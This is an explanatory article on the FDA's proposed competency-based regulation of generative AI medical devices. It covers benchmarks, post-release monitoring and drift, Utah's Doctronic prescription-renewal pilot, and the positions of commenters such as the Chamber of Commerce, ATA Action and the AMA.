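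The pass mark also needs a benchmark. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". The panel is probably the stricter standard, since half of all clinicians are at or below the median. Neither may be the right benchmark for someone who can't see a clinician.

The number of cases needed is also unresolved. Lenz considers the five approaches reasonable and notes that other kinds of device provide precedents, but she expects sample sizes and statistics to be difficult. She also thinks the FDA should first explain how a maker is to specify what a device with variable outputs must do, which has to be settled before a grader can judge whether its answers pass.

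### Trading early evidence for later monitoring

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitored the product closely afterwards. The maker might periodically rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as the users, the data or the model change.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade between studies before release and monitoring afterward, which an Innolitics author proposed to the FDA's advisers in 2024. He argues that a study before release covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and testing, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome,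 but the point about changing software is sound.

Monitoring finds errors after patients have encountered them, and it needs a lot of data. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's conversations contain a serious error and that an update doubles the rate to 4%. Clinicians who review 100 conversations would expect to find four with serious errors instead of two. But even without the update, about one in seven samples of that size would contain four or more. If they reviewed 1,000 conversations, they would expect to find 40 instead of 20, and the difference would be hard to miss.

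In a hospital, a company can compare the software's answer with the eventual diagnosis in the patient's record, but for an app that people use at home, it usually has no record of what happened after the conversation. Monitoring is therefore weakest for unsupervised patient use, so the FDA has the least reason to accept limited evidence before release for that use.

If a company builds an app on another firm's model, an update to the model could alter the app's advice even if the company changes nothing. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates, and whether model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. Device makers could then refer to that file, with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove their product safe. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for advance notice of changes and the right to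 keep using a fixed version.

### Licences for software

The competency approach draws on proposals to license clinical AI much as clinicians are licensed. Innolitics reports that the FDA cites a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* and a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*. Emanuel also co-wrote the argument that physicians may soon make AI's results worse. If he is right, supervision by a doctor is a poor long-term safeguard, and testing the software itself becomes more important.

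Lenz lists the parts of medical regulation that the FDA used as its model: training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The agency adopted the sequence of tests but did not propose a licence. A licence allows a doctor to treat a wide range of conditions and to judge which cases are beyond her competence, whereas FDA authorisation covers a particular intended use.

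The comparison with doctors also has limits. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), but nobody thought this made it a doctor. Examiners can assume that a person who passes has many ordinary abilities they never tested, such as noticing that a patient has turned grey, but they cannot assume this of software. If one doctor misunderstands a rare disease, the mistake affects her own patients, but a fault in a popular model could affect everyone who asks about that disease.

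It is unclear how much of this the FDA could do under current law. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before release fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring after release may need new powers. She adds that the agency has been reluctant to accept data collected after release in place of evidence from before it, although its own guidance allows this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and fear confusion among regulators.

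Confusion would arise where device law and state licensing law overlap. The two rarely conflict when software only advises a doctor. But if software diagnoses a patient and prescribes a drug by itself, the FDA might find it safe as a device while state law still requires a licensed person to sign the prescription. A state could also drop that requirement for software the FDA has not found safe, which Utah has begun to test.

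### Removing the doctor in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state ran it as a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for a limited trial. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections.

Physicians review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a physician approving each one. On the FDA's grid, Doctronic would move from supervised to fully autonomous action, while the consequences of an error stayed the same. Those consequences are often milder than for a new prescription, because another clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. They can still be serious if the patient's kidneys have since begun to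 fail or the patient has started another drug that interacts with it.

A threshold of 250 gives limited assurance. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in every 100,000 renewals. This calculation also assumes that the physicians catch every error. Suppose that the software is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch about a third of its errors, as the physicians did in the CORA study. There would then be about an 18% chance that they reported none at all:

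(1 − 0.02 × 0.34)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

Reviewing a prescription may be easier than answering CORA's questions, so the real chance could be lower. One way to find out would be to plant known errors among the 250 renewals and count how many the physicians catch.

Doctronic's published results compare its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases, not on renewals. The company reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%. The gap is plausible because different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment. But agreement does not prove that either the AI or the clinician was right, and agreement on urgent care is weak evidence about renewals, where the main danger is a change in the patient that makes a familiar drug unsafe.

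In Britain, the National Commission on AI regulation in health care, which advises the MHRA, recommended *supervised early authorisation* in September 2026. This would let a product come into use sooner, provided someone supervises it while evidence accumulates. Unlike Utah's threshold, which concerns when a doctor may stop approving each result, the British proposal is mainly about when a product may enter use.

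Both approaches treat supervision as a temporary source of evidence as well as a safeguard. This suits repetitive tasks such as renewals, where cases are alike, better than diagnosis, where a tool could handle 250 ordinary headaches correctly before its first case of bleeding in the brain. With one melanoma in every thousand moles that the public photographs, there would be about a 78% chance that 250 supervised cases for the mole classifier contained no melanoma (0.999²⁵⁰). A threshold for diagnostic software would have to be based on the number of dangerous cases instead of all cases.

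### What commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Many commenters accepted that riskier functions need more evidence, but they disagreed about whether a patient's involvement makes a function riskier and who should be responsible for its errors.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers, AI developers and hospitals, opposed any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It argued that the FDA should look at the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including the urgency of the case and the qualifications of anyone who reviews the output. It contrasted a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medicine.

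That approach would distinguish supervised from unsupervised advice, which the grid does not. But it depends on the appointment taking place. In the Boston trial of AMIE, every patient already had an appointment. Users of a public app that tells them to discuss a result with their doctor may not have a doctor, or may not go. For those users, the presumption the Chamber rejects would often be correct.

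The Chamber also feared that the grid could become a new classification system without any change in the law. If a small difference in wording led to much heavier requirements, companies would design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. Companies already have a similar incentive under the IMDRF's grid. The Chamber asked for objective criteria with worked examples. It also disliked the word "competency", because it may suggest that software has general, human-like ability, and preferred tests of specific tasks.

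ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, supported the two axes but objected to comparing AI with an ideal visit to a doctor. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wanted the FDA to compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get, which in some rural and poor areas may be a six-month wait or no care at all. ATA Action's members could profit from easier approval, but the argument is a good one for patients without access to care.

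A standard that depends on the user's access to a dermatologist is difficult to apply to a national approval. The FDA normally authorises a device for the whole country, so one decision would cover a woman who lives near five dermatologists and a man who lives three hours from one. The agency could limit the intended use to people who face a long wait, but an app would have to rely on users to report their wait accurately. The agency could instead require accuracy high enough to benefit both people, but that would deny the man a mediocre tool that would still help him.

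Doctors' organisations were concerned about control as well as safety. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked the FDA for oversight based on risk. In June its delegates had adopted a resolution calling for a study of how governments might regulate and license autonomous clinical AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). Avani Patel, a doctor from Mississippi, told the meeting that AI should "augment, not replace physicians". Physicians have a professional interest in that position, and the evidence that their review improves AI's answers is mixed. But they also know what a patient's history tends to leave out, and most tests of AI don't measure this.

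Provider groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, reasoning that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). ATA Action also called for manufacturers to be accountable. The American Hospital Association sent its own recommendations on the last day for comments (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

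The providers' case for holding the maker liable is strong for faults that no doctor could see, such as an update that makes a model worse at recognising sepsis. It is weaker if a doctor had the time and information to catch a mistake but approved it anyway. Supervised use works only if the supervisor has reason to check, and moving all liability to the maker would remove one such reason. If a patient uses a tool without a supervising doctor, the choice of who is liable is mainly between the maker and the patient.

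Patients' views are clearer from an earlier FDA request for comments on how to monitor AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reported that it drew more than 100 responses. Patients wanted stronger reporting of problems after release, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting. Device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules, and industry groups opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every product. If the FDA accepted less evidence before release and companies avoided new duties afterwards, patients would bear the uncertainty that monitoring is meant to reduce.
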